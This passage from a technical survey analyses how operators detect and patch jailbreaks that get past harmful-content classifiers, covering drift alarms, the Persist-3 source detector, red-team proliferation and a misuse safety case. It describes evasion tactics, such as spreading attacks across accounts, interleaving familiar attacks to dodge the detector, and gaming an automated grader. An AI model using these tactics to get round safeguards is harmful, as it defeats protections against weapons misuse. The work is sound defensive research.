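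This is close to the best possible speed, because the multipliers assume that the operator already knows the new miss rate. Tolerating a higher miss rate also makes detection slower. If the operator wanted an alarm only for miss rates above 2%, even the best bet would need about 400 requests, or four days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same trade-off for a related method, whose expected delay depends inversely on how much the average loss rises.

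A long quiet period makes the simple bet much slower to raise an alarm. After 100 days at a 1% miss rate, the stake would have shrunk so much that it would take about two more months with the new jailbreak to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The operator then controls the average time between false alarms, but no longer has the 5% limit on the chance of ever having one.

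Late labels delay the alarm by the same amount of time. If reviewers label only blocked requests, the stake keeps shrinking and the alarm never goes off.

### Separating mild changes from harmful ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a test martingale with reweighting so that the system adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm only when it can't. The main martingale uses labels to measure how wrong each prediction was, and it tends to grow when these errors no longer look like those in the calibration set. A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it detects a change in them, the system starts to estimate density ratios and reweights the calibration examples for the main martingale.

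Comparing the two martingales can also suggest the cause of an alarm. If only the main one raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. A new jailbreak would normally be the second case, since the requests are still harmful but their wording is unlike anything in the calibration set.

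In one test on medical spending data, the inputs changed in a way that made predictions easier, and coverage went up. An ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, while the reweighted one adapted and did not. In another test, on images, the reweighted martingale raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for mild ones.

Prinster and colleagues also compared their method's speed with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on three datasets where the relationship between inputs and labels changed. These are the average delays, in labelled cases, with reweighting in use:

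| Dataset | Martingale, limited chance of ever raising a false alarm | Loss tracking, same limit | Martingale, limited frequency of false alarms | Loss tracking, same frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast as loss tracking when the operator wanted to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. When the operator instead limited how often false alarms occur, which suits a service that runs for years, the martingale had a small advantage on one dataset and none on another. Its alarms are also less specific, because it can respond to any change in the errors, while loss tracking responds only when the average loss rises.

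The guarantee against false alarms needed a correction. The first four versions of *WATCH* claimed that the weighted p-values were independent under conditions that were too general. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the missing condition, that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. This condition holds in the setting they tested, so the experimental results stand, but attackers who react to the latest response could easily violate it.

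Like loss tracking, the main martingale can't measure a harmful-content classifier's error on a missed request that nobody labels. The second martingale needs no labels, but it would respond to benign drift as well as to attacks. *WATCH* also relies on accurate density ratios, and its experiments used only tabular data and small images. Density ratios estimated from a language model's embeddings could collapse as they did in Leong's study, and *WATCH* might then raise an alarm for harmless changes that it should have adapted to.

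## Recognising attacks from an unknown source

Most drift alarms respond to any change in traffic, so they can go off when attackers switch from one jailbreak to another, even if the operator already has examples of both. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test only whether any known attack source explains the most recent attack prompts. An attack source is one jailbreak method applied to one language model.

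Under this definition, a switch from role-play to translation should not raise an alarm if the operator has calibration examples of both, but a switch to a technique without any examples should. By contrast, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) treats any departure from one common distribution as a change. It wouldn't work either to test each known source separately and raise an alarm when any one of them fits badly. Role-play prompts never look like translation prompts, so the operator has to raise the alarm only when every known source fits badly.

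A detector that ignores switches between known sources can fail to warn an operator that the miss rate has risen above its target. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of harmful requests that use a known technique, and these make up 2% of all harmful requests. If every attacker moved to that technique, the overall miss rate would rise to 20%, and the detector would not raise an alarm even if it worked perfectly.

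### How Persist-3 works

Qian and colleagues call their main detector Persist-3. It uses the internal representation that the attacked model computes for each prompt before answering:

1. Reduce the representation to at most 32 dimensions with principal component analysis.
2. For each known source, measure the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from that source's average. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the source's own prompts vary a lot.
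3. For each known source, calculate a p-value, which is (1 + the number of calibration prompts from that source that are at least as far away) / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts from that source.
4. Convert each p-value to −log p, the evidence against that source, and average it over the latest 10 prompts.
5. Take the smallest of these averages, which is the evidence against the best-fitting source.
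6. Raise an alarm if this minimum is at or above a set limit for three prompts in a row.

If a prompt comes from a source, its p-value against that source is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, by the same rank argument that justifies the conformal threshold, and the evidence averages about 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives evidence of 4.6. The main experiment used a limit of 2.556, which ten p-values of about 0.08 would just reach.

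The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. Suppose half the prompts from a new technique resemble known source A and half resemble known source B. Each prompt gives evidence of 0.8 against the source it resembles and 4.8 against the other. Averaging first gives 2.8 against both sources, so the minimum is above the limit. Taking the minimum first gives 0.8 for every prompt, so the average stays at 0.8, well below the limit. Averaging first checks whether any single known source fits the whole window. In one comparison, averaging first detected 45.2% of unseen sources, and taking the minimum first detected 40.0%.

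However, a window containing a switch from A to B looks exactly like this new technique. Persist-3 can therefore raise a false alarm after a switch between known sources, until the old prompts have left its memory.

Requiring three crossings in a row prevents many chance alarms, so the operator can use a lower limit. Qian and colleagues recalibrated the limit for each version on short streams. The detector that needed only one crossing found 20.7% of unseen sources, while Persist-3, which needs three in a row, found 46.7%.

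### The false-alarm and detection bounds

Each decision depends only on the latest 12 prompts, because it uses three overlapping windows of 10 prompts that together cover 12. After a switch, the old source stops affecting the calculation once 12 new prompts have arrived. In a test with shorter streams, 507 of 10,640 switches between known sources led to an alarm, all within 11 prompts of the switch.

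The false-alarm bound applies when all 12 prompts come from one known source. An alarm then requires all three window averages against that source to reach the limit, so their sum must be at least three times the limit. That sum counts the 12 prompts with weights 1, 2, 3 (eight times), 2 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded numbers can stray from its mean, gives

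chance of an alarm ≤ exp(−2 × 10.98 × (limit − μ)² / b²)

Here μ is the average evidence against the true source and b = log(n + 1) is the largest possible evidence. The 10.98 is 30² divided by 82, the sum of the squared weights, so the three windows together count as about 11 independent prompts instead of 30.

The bound assumes that prompts from the source are independent draws, that the operator fixed the detector and its limit without looking at the stream, and that the limit is above μ. It also covers only a single moment chosen in advance. Judging by the size of one of the study's datasets, there were about 130 calibration prompts per source. Then b is 4.88 and μ is about 1, so the bound at a limit of 2.556 is roughly 10%. Adding this up over a stream of hundreds of prompts gives more than 100%, so the bound is uninformative for the stream as a whole. The low false-alarm rates in the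 experiments therefore come from tuning the limit on streams of known attacks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them elsewhere.

For an unseen source, let Δ be the smallest margin, over all K known sources, by which the average evidence exceeds the limit. Once 12 prompts from the new source have arrived,

chance of an alarm ≥ 1 − 3K × exp(−2 × 10 × Δ² / b²)

where b is now the largest value for any known source. The smallest margin matters because a new source that resembles even one known source is hard to recognise. This bound is also loose. With seven known sources and a margin of 1, it is negative, and guaranteeing a 90% chance of detection would take a window of 64 prompts instead of 10.

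The margin predicted which attacks were hard to detect. Its correlation with the detection rate across the study's eleven attack methods was 0.98, although both come from the same evidence scores. If a new source produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that relies on those p-values can tell them apart.

### Fewer than half of unseen sources detected

Qian and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The eleven attack methods included machine-generated suffixes, automated searches for effective prompts, and human-written jailbreaks. In each of 330 configurations, the researchers held out one source and calibrated on other sources. Each test stream contained 1,000 attack prompts, and streams with a switch changed source after the first 500.

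They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream. At each prompt, SR-DKW takes the largest p-value over the known sources, adds a margin for calibration error, and updates a running total:

new total = (1 + old total) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p))

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Values of p below one half increase the multiplier, so weak evidence can build up over hundreds of prompts. A third detector, SR-RAW, leaves out the margin. For each detector, the researchers set the limit so that at most 1% of validation streams from one known source, and 5% of those with a switch between known sources, raised an alarm.

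| Detector | False alarms, one known source | Alarms, switch between known sources | Unseen sources detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| SR-RAW | 8 of 1,835 | 0% | 72.0% |

The cumulative detectors did better mainly because they used more data. When SR-DKW could use only the latest 10 prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, below that of Persist-3.

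A long memory makes false alarms depend more on how long the detector runs. In a follow-up with limits set on short streams, SR-DKW raised false alarms in none of the 40-prompt streams but in 14.8% of the 1,000-prompt streams. For Persist-3, the rate rose from 0.05% to 1.0%. An operator who prefers SR-DKW for its higher detection rate would need to calibrate it for the stream length it will monitor, or restart it regularly.

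The detection rates are uncertain. Resampling the eleven attack methods gave a 95% interval of 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3's detection rate. The researchers already knew earlier results on unseen sources when they designed this data split, and they describe the evaluation as exploratory. In the short-stream version of the test, dividing the same prompts differently lowered detection from 46.7% to 41.4%.

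### Adding a detector to a guardrail

In a second experiment, an alarm made the system escalate every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review. The researchers added this to two existing guardrails, MTK, which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced, and Prompt Guard 2. They replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2, with 40 prompts from a known source followed by 40 from an unseen one. The table shows the share of 1,729 originally successful attacks that each system blocked or escalated, averaged over 50 configurations:

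| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains are 7 to 10 percentage points, but even the best combination missed half of the successful attacks. The replay also counts every escalated attack as stopped, and its attackers don't adapt to the defences.

An added detector can't lower these percentages, because it only adds escalations to the guardrail's own. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the gains therefore don't show that recognising sources works better than another way of escalating the same number of prompts. They tried the same 10-prompt, three-crossing rule on each guardrail's own risk score, and it stopped no additional attacks. But they calibrated this version more strictly, so the comparison isn't fair.

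A rough calculation suggests that random escalation might have done about as well within these streams. MTK intervened on about 62% of prompts in streams that switched between known sources. If it intervened at the same rate here, it left about 11,000 of the 29,200 prompts alone, and 1,047 of those (9.5 per 100) were successful attacks. Persist-3 stopped 7.3 successful attacks per 100 extra prompts it escalated. For Prompt Guard 2, the corresponding figures are 6.1 and 5.3. If the assumption is right, the detector picks out streams that deserve attention but not the dangerous prompts within them.

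### One account is a better fit than pooled traffic

Every prompt in these experiments was an attack. But harmful requests are so rare in the running example that a window of ten requests would almost always be entirely benign. There is no reason to expect benign requests to resemble any known attack, so Persist-3 might report an unknown source almost continuously.

Treating benign traffic as one more known source would stop those alarms but hide the attacks. With 130 benign calibration prompts, one attack among nine benign requests would raise the average evidence against the benign source from about 1 to at most 1.4, far below the limit. A test designed for diluted attacks suits pooled traffic better. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes such a test, which compares a batch of hidden states with an attack-free reference. However, it tests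 for any departure from benign traffic, not specifically for a new source.

The operator could instead monitor only confirmed harmful requests, but these come from many attackers using different techniques, so the source may change with almost every request. Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 61% of streams when Qian and colleagues switched between known sources every five prompts, and in 2.7% when they switched every 40 prompts.

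A long run from one source is more likely within a single account. Companies already review account activity. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. Reading a model's internal representations is also practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a deployed system that uses them to screen all traffic with a computing overhead of about 1%, though it judges each exchange separately.

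Real accounts may still send too few attacks for Persist-3's detection bound, which needs 12 prompts from the new source. Persist-3 can raise an alarm as early as the third prompt in a new stream by averaging whatever has arrived so far, but the bound doesn't cover alarms that early. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) counted how often seven popular jailbreak prompts appeared in a million chatbot conversations. The average number of uses per user, with users estimated from IP addresses, ranged from 4.4 to 18.5, and only one prompt averaged more than 12. These averages don't show how often the heaviest users sent the prompts, and those users matter most here. Many of the jailbreaks were also for erotic content, so people seeking help with weapons may behave differently.

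An account's harmless requests would also have to be filtered out, most obviously by the classifier itself. But the classifier flags only 40% of requests that use the example's new jailbreak, so by the time an account had 12 flagged requests, it would have sent about 30 that used the jailbreak, and about 18 would have got through.

Attackers who know about the detector can make detection harder by spreading requests over several accounts or mixing in familiar attacks. When unseen and known sources alternated every three prompts, Persist-3 detected 8% of the unseen segments, compared with 45% when they alternated every 12. It still raised at least one alarm during an unseen segment in 61% of streams. Neither the theorems nor these tests cover an attacker who watches the detector and times each switch to avoid it.

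### What to do after an alarm

An alarm on an account can trigger a stricter review of that account's later requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar response, in which the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

Reviewers can also use an alarm to find missed attacks. If they read all 30 requests from the account in the example, they would find the 18 that the classifier missed, whereas a random 1% audit would find a missed attack that used the technique about once a month. Source detection is therefore useful even with a modest detection rate.

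However, the alarm doesn't bring the miss rate back to its target, because it doesn't change the classifier's threshold. It shows only that the prompts look unfamiliar, and the classifier may already catch all of them. A lack of alarms also doesn't rule out a new source, since Persist-3 failed to detect more than half of the unseen sources in the main test.

The prompts that set off the alarm are also a poor basis for a new threshold, because the detector selected them for being unusually far from known attacks. They may not be exchangeable with later requests from the same source. Qian and colleagues prove a coverage result for a system that adds the new source to its data, but the result requires labelled examples collected after the alarm, and they haven't tested the procedure. If the new technique were used five times a day, collecting the 99 examples needed for a separate 1% threshold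 would take about 20 days, even if reviewers found every one.

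## Refreshing the calibration set with new red-team attacks

Collecting 99 real examples of a new technique can take weeks, but a red team can produce examples much sooner. The operator can add them to the training data, which patches the classifier, or to the calibration data, which moves the threshold. Most published work on refreshing red-team data is about patching.

### Turning one attack into a thousand

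Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how well a developer can block a new kind of attack after seeing only a few examples of it. Their method, jailbreak proliferation, works as follows:

1. Take an attack that succeeded.
2. Ask a language model to summarise its strategy, then to write a similar attack that makes a different harmful request.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each attack strategy.
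4. Update the defence using the observed attacks, the new variants and some benign prompts.

The test covered six published attack strategies. Each strategy had separate test sets for the version the defence had been exposed to and for a changed version, which imitated an attacker adapting a blocked method. The attacks targeted three language models, each protected by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

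The best of five defences fine-tuned the classifier. Given one example of each attack strategy, it cut the share of successful attacks by 99.6% for familiar versions and 93.6% for changed ones. A filter of text-matching rules also worked well on familiar versions but lost much more of its effect on changed ones.

When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the observed attacks alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets. Adding the generated variants reduced this to about 1.3%.

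In the running example, suppose a patch cut successful attacks by a factor of 15 and misses fell by the same factor. The new jailbreak's miss rate would drop from 60% to 4%, and total misses would drop from 3.95 a day to 1.15, close to the target of one. Misses may not fall by the same factor, however, because an attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer, whereas a miss counts even if the model refuses.

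The changed attacks in the benchmark were also versions of strategies the developer had seen, so the results are weak evidence about entirely new strategies. The method can't start until somebody finds a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers after the model has given them.

The fine-tuned classifier's threshold was set to keep the refusal rate the same as before the update. The update therefore catches more attacks with a similar number of false positives, but it doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate.

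### What thousands of hours of red teaming measured

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to block help with chemical, biological and other weapons. Language models write most of the classifiers' training examples, based on a list of permitted and forbidden content. Developers can cover a new kind of harm by changing the list, and a new kind of attack by rewriting the examples in the style of that attack.

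The bug-bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* had about 183 active participants, who tried to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. One had seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, which no choice of threshold would prevent.

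The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be 440,000 requests a day in the running example. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic reports that it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test on attacks built from techniques left out of its training data. The researchers chose its thresholds to block as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed limits, so they were not aiming for a particular miss rate either.

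Further red teaming found ways around this design, which checked requests and answers separately. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, and two cheaper versions that send only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives:

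| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability, which gave the system the lowest rate per attempt, but one is too few to show that it was the most robust. If its true rate were the same as the previous system's, they would still have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the oldest system's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time.

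The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The improvement seems smaller against Anthropic's more recent version of the old design, which has a refusal rate of 0.073% in the table.

These results measure how hard it is to find an attack that works repeatedly, which may matter more for weapons than the share of single requests that get through. None of the figures is a miss rate, because many harmful requests could get past the classifier without any one attack answering more than five questions. However, expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

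### How quickly developers respond

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of whether training a classifier on variants of known attacks (proliferation) helps it block later ones. The company split about 16,000 red-team prompts into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

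This is good evidence that old attacks help a classifier recognise later ones. But the people who wrote the later attacks were trying to beat the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how quickly they would have found a way around the new one. The patch also raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, though deploying it could add days. Anthropic said it could often fix a vulnerability within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months.

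In a 2026 risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it knows of no publicly available universal jailbreaks for these classifiers since May 2025. It had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that its bounty programme and outside testers had found, but these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

Until it is patched, the example's jailbreak causes 2.95 more misses per day than the target allows, so a response time of 1 to 10 days leads to about 3 to 30 extra misses. Finding the jailbreak could take much longer, since a random 1% audit catches one of its misses only about every 33 days, enough time for nearly 100 extra misses.

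Developers mainly rely on outside testers to find jailbreaks before attackers do. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month. In *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), OpenAI announced that its programme for biological risks would become permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic says that US and UK government teams also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company is using to strengthen its safeguards.

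The 2025 report described offline monitoring, in which slower and more accurate classifiers search past real traffic for missed jailbreaks. In the risk report, Anthropic says it has de-emphasised this because the results weren't useful enough to act on. Anthropic again lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for a later model, Claude Fable 5, and says it gave that model's classifiers a larger safety margin than those for other models. A larger margin can reduce misses before anyone has discovered a new technique, but it also produces more false positives.

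### Attacks used for a patch can't set the threshold

Suppose the operator trains the classifier on 500 of the 999 calibration attacks, and all 500 then get very high scores. The tenth lowest score among the 999 is now the tenth lowest among the 499 attacks left out of training. A new attack of the same kind has a 10/500 chance of scoring below it, so the true miss rate is 2%, double the target. Calibrating on only those 499 attacks gives the correct threshold, their fifth lowest score.

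Dividing the attacks at random isn't enough if many are variants of one another. A classifier trained on one variant will probably give the others high scores too, although it may still miss a different attack. The operator should therefore keep all variants of an attack on the same side of the split, and preferably all attacks by the same person.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* follows the second approach in one test, which uses about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work never went into the training data. But the researchers used the same test results to choose the weights for combining two classifiers. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did nearly as well. An operator who wants a valid threshold would need a third set of attacks for making such choices.

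Keeping calibration attacks out of the training data slows down patching, because the classifier can't learn from them. Anthropic can train on the attacks its bounty participants submit, but to calibrate a threshold as well, it would have to leave some participants' attacks out of training, even if they revealed a serious weakness. If it later used those attacks for a patch, it would need new ones for calibration.

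### One threshold for all known techniques

Even without the adaptive rule, an operator can calibrate a threshold for each known technique and apply the lowest one to all traffic. Lowering a threshold never increases misses, so the expected miss rate is at most 1% for each known technique and therefore for any mixture of them.

This covers the switches between known techniques that a source detector ignores. If each technique has the same number of calibration attacks, it even protects against attackers who wait until the operator has set the threshold and then choose the technique with the highest miss rate:

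1. Pick any miss rate u. For each technique, find the score below which a share u of its requests fall, and take the technique for which this score is lowest.
2. If any technique's miss rate exceeds u, the shared threshold must be above that lowest score.
3. The chosen technique's own threshold is at least as high as the shared one, so its miss rate would have exceeded u even if the operator had calibrated it alone.

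For every u, the highest miss rate among the techniques is therefore no more likely to exceed u than the miss rate of one technique calibrated alone, so the highest miss rate also averages at most 1%. The argument doesn't cover attackers who find one request that works and keep resending it.

Ten techniques need 990 examples at the minimum of 99 each, which is about the size of the running example's calibration set, but the resulting threshold is much stricter. With 99 examples, each technique's threshold is its lowest score, so the shared threshold is the lowest of all 990 scores. If the operator pooled the same attacks instead, the threshold would be the ninth-lowest score. If all ten techniques had the same score distribution, the stricter threshold would miss only about 0.1% of attacks, and the operator would block more benign requests than the target requires.

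The hardest technique to detect determines the threshold for all requests. Adding the example's new jailbreak to the calibration set would mean lowering the threshold until the classifier caught 99% of the requests that use it, instead of 40%. If that would block too many benign requests, patching the classifier is better, because it can raise the attacks' scores without lowering the threshold.

### Keeping only recent attacks

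A rolling window adds newly labelled attacks to the calibration set and drops the oldest. This helps if attacks change gradually, but a window that spans several months always contains some outdated examples.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* provides a bound on the resulting error. It compares the original data with the data after swapping one calibration example and the next request, using total variation distance, then averages this distance over all the examples in the window. If all the requests are independent, the distance for each swap is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two requests. The extra miss rate is therefore at most

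2 × average distance between the calibration attacks' distributions and the next request's

Suppose attacks drift by 0.5% in total variation each month, and the window contains equal numbers of attacks from each of the past four months. The distances from the next request are at most 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, which average 1.25%. The bound allows 2.5 percentage points of extra misses, so the guaranteed limit on the miss rate is 3.5% instead of 1%.

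For independent requests, a more direct argument removes the factor of two. If the next request came from the same distribution as a randomly chosen calibration attack, swapping the two shows that the chance of a miss would be at most k/n, or 1% when the threshold is the tenth lowest of 1,000 scores. Using the real next request's distribution instead adds at most the distance between the two distributions, which averages 1.25 percentage points. This lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the miss rate to 2.25%, still more than twice the target.

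A shorter window contains fewer outdated attacks but also fewer attacks overall. These figures assume 250 newly labelled attacks a month:

| Window | Threshold | Average miss rate without drift | Standard deviation between calibration sets | Extra misses allowed by the published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | Tenth lowest of 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Two months | Fifth lowest of 500 | 1.0% | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
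| One month | Second lowest of 250 | 0.8% | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |

Even the one-month window only guarantees a miss rate of at most 1.8%. The real rate may well be lower, because the bound assumes that all the drift produces requests the classifier misses.

A sudden change is harder for a long window to handle. Suppose the new jailbreak arrives all at once and its missed requests score below every familiar attack. Suppose also that the 250 attacks labelled each month are a random sample of all harmful requests, including missed ones. With the four-month window, the miss rate would typically change as follows:

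| Months of new data in the window | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95% |
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% |

The window reaches the target only once it contains no old attacks. An operator who learns about the jailbreak earlier, perhaps from an alarm, could discard the old data or calibrate separately for the new technique. But a sample of 250 attacks a month contains only 12 or 13 examples of the new technique, so collecting 99 would take about eight months.

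### Why red-team attacks may not represent real ones

A red team could supply the 99 examples within days, but real attackers may send something different, partly because of bounty rules. In the 2025 programme, participants earned money once they got half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to continue, whereas a real attacker might need the rest. The choice of questions also affected the sample, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

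Some successful participants exploited the automated grader instead of the classifier, for example by producing very long answers that matched more items on the grader's checklist. Such attacks would be poor calibration examples for requests from people who need usable instructions.

The operator's choice of which attempts to keep also matters. A red teamer may fail many times before finding an attack that works, while people who later copy the attack skip the failures. The red team for Anthropic's newest system made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. A threshold calibrated to miss 1% of those attempts could miss about 1,980 of them, so it might easily let that one attack through. If the attack became public, it could account for most real attempts the following week.

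Keeping only the successful attacks has the opposite problem. All of them got past the old classifier, so a threshold that catches 99% of them may be far lower than ordinary attacks require. If real attacks are easier to catch, that threshold would meet the miss-rate target but could block many benign requests unnecessarily.

Generating variants doesn't make up for a small sample of attacks. A thousand variants of one attack show how well the classifier handles that attack, but little about what the next attacker will try. If each attacker has their own method, the operator should count attackers rather than prompts as independent examples. A 1% target would then require attacks from at least 99 people, which is more than half of the active participants in the 2025 programme.

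### A safety case that plans for failure

Even if red-team data can't guarantee a miss rate, they may help show that misses are unlikely to cause a disaster. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

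One approach replaces the miss rate with the time it takes to get around the safeguards. Red teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get each additional answer. A separate test estimates the time lost when accounts are banned.

An "uplift model" then turns these times into an estimate of risk. It starts with the annual risk in a given situation:

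attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over the different amounts of time that novices are willing to spend on an attempt. The uplift is the difference between this risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant at all. (The published formula for the second risk appears to contain a misprint, since it uses the success rate with an unsafeguarded assistant.)

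Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying attackers. If r requests take time r/Q without safeguards, where Q is the number of requests per unit of time, and getting around the safeguards takes an extra E(r), then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) = chance without safeguards after r/Q

Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests, which would take 10 weeks without safeguards, and getting around the safeguards takes another 30 weeks. The attacker then reaches the same chance of success after 40 weeks instead of 10. If 30% of attackers would persist for 10 weeks but only 2% for 40, the safeguards reduce the number who complete all 100 requests by a factor of 15.

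This approach shows why an average miss rate, such as the service's overall 3.95%, can be misleading. If each try takes five minutes and succeeds independently, an attacker whose requests get through 1% of the time needs about eight hours per success. An attacker who knows the new jailbreak gets through 60% of the time and needs about eight minutes.

### What happens if the safeguards suddenly fail

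The hypothetical developer estimates the risk before launch and continues red teaming afterwards. The red team can search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk is about to exceed a fixed limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Allowing a month is reasonable only if the risk stays within the limit during that time. The safety case therefore has to bound the harm that would follow if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by assuming that a universal jailbreak appears and everyone can use the assistant as if it had no safeguards. In the simulation, people partway through an attempt keep their progress. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough.

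The published code for the simulation appears to count earlier progress twice. For example, if an attempt had a 2% chance of success when the jailbreak appeared and should later have a 5% chance, the code would give 7%. This makes the simulated risk rise too quickly, so correcting it would give the developer more time.

A more serious problem is that the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month begins when the evaluation detects the danger, which leaves two months to find the jailbreak. In the running example, a 1% audit has about a 17% chance of finding none of the new jailbreak's misses in 60 days. If the jailbreak caused only one miss a day, the chance would be about 55%. A bounty programme may find the jailbreak sooner, but not if everyone who knows about it keeps it secret.

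The hypothetical developer also updates its models with newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A daily update seems optimistic, because Anthropic stated a range of 1 to 10 days and later admitted that fixes took longer than hoped. During the evaluation, the developer makes updates more often, because it also patches the system after a red teamer gets three answers. Clymer and colleagues consider this fair because they assume that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If an attacker could save dozens of answers in one session and use them later, the test would overestimate the protection.

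Other assumptions could also make the risk estimate too low. The uplift model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. They could instead use the assistant only for the questions that matter most and find the other answers elsewhere, which would reduce the delay. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, although news that one works could attract more people. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but argue that developers can choose cautious values to compensate. They also call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, several of which come from expert judgement.

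The argument depends most on how long it takes to cause serious harm. For biological weapons, Anthropic similarly expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but it acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session. If a few answers were enough, a developer couldn't respond in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

In the running example, a classifier that missed everything for 30 days would let through 3,000 harmful requests instead of the 30 that the target allows. The operator would have to show that answering those requests was unlikely to lead to a disaster before it could fix the classifier or restrict access. It might be able to show this if most were minor requests from people who would soon give up, but not if even a few answers gave someone everything they needed to build a weapon, because restoring the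 1% miss rate a month later would be too late.
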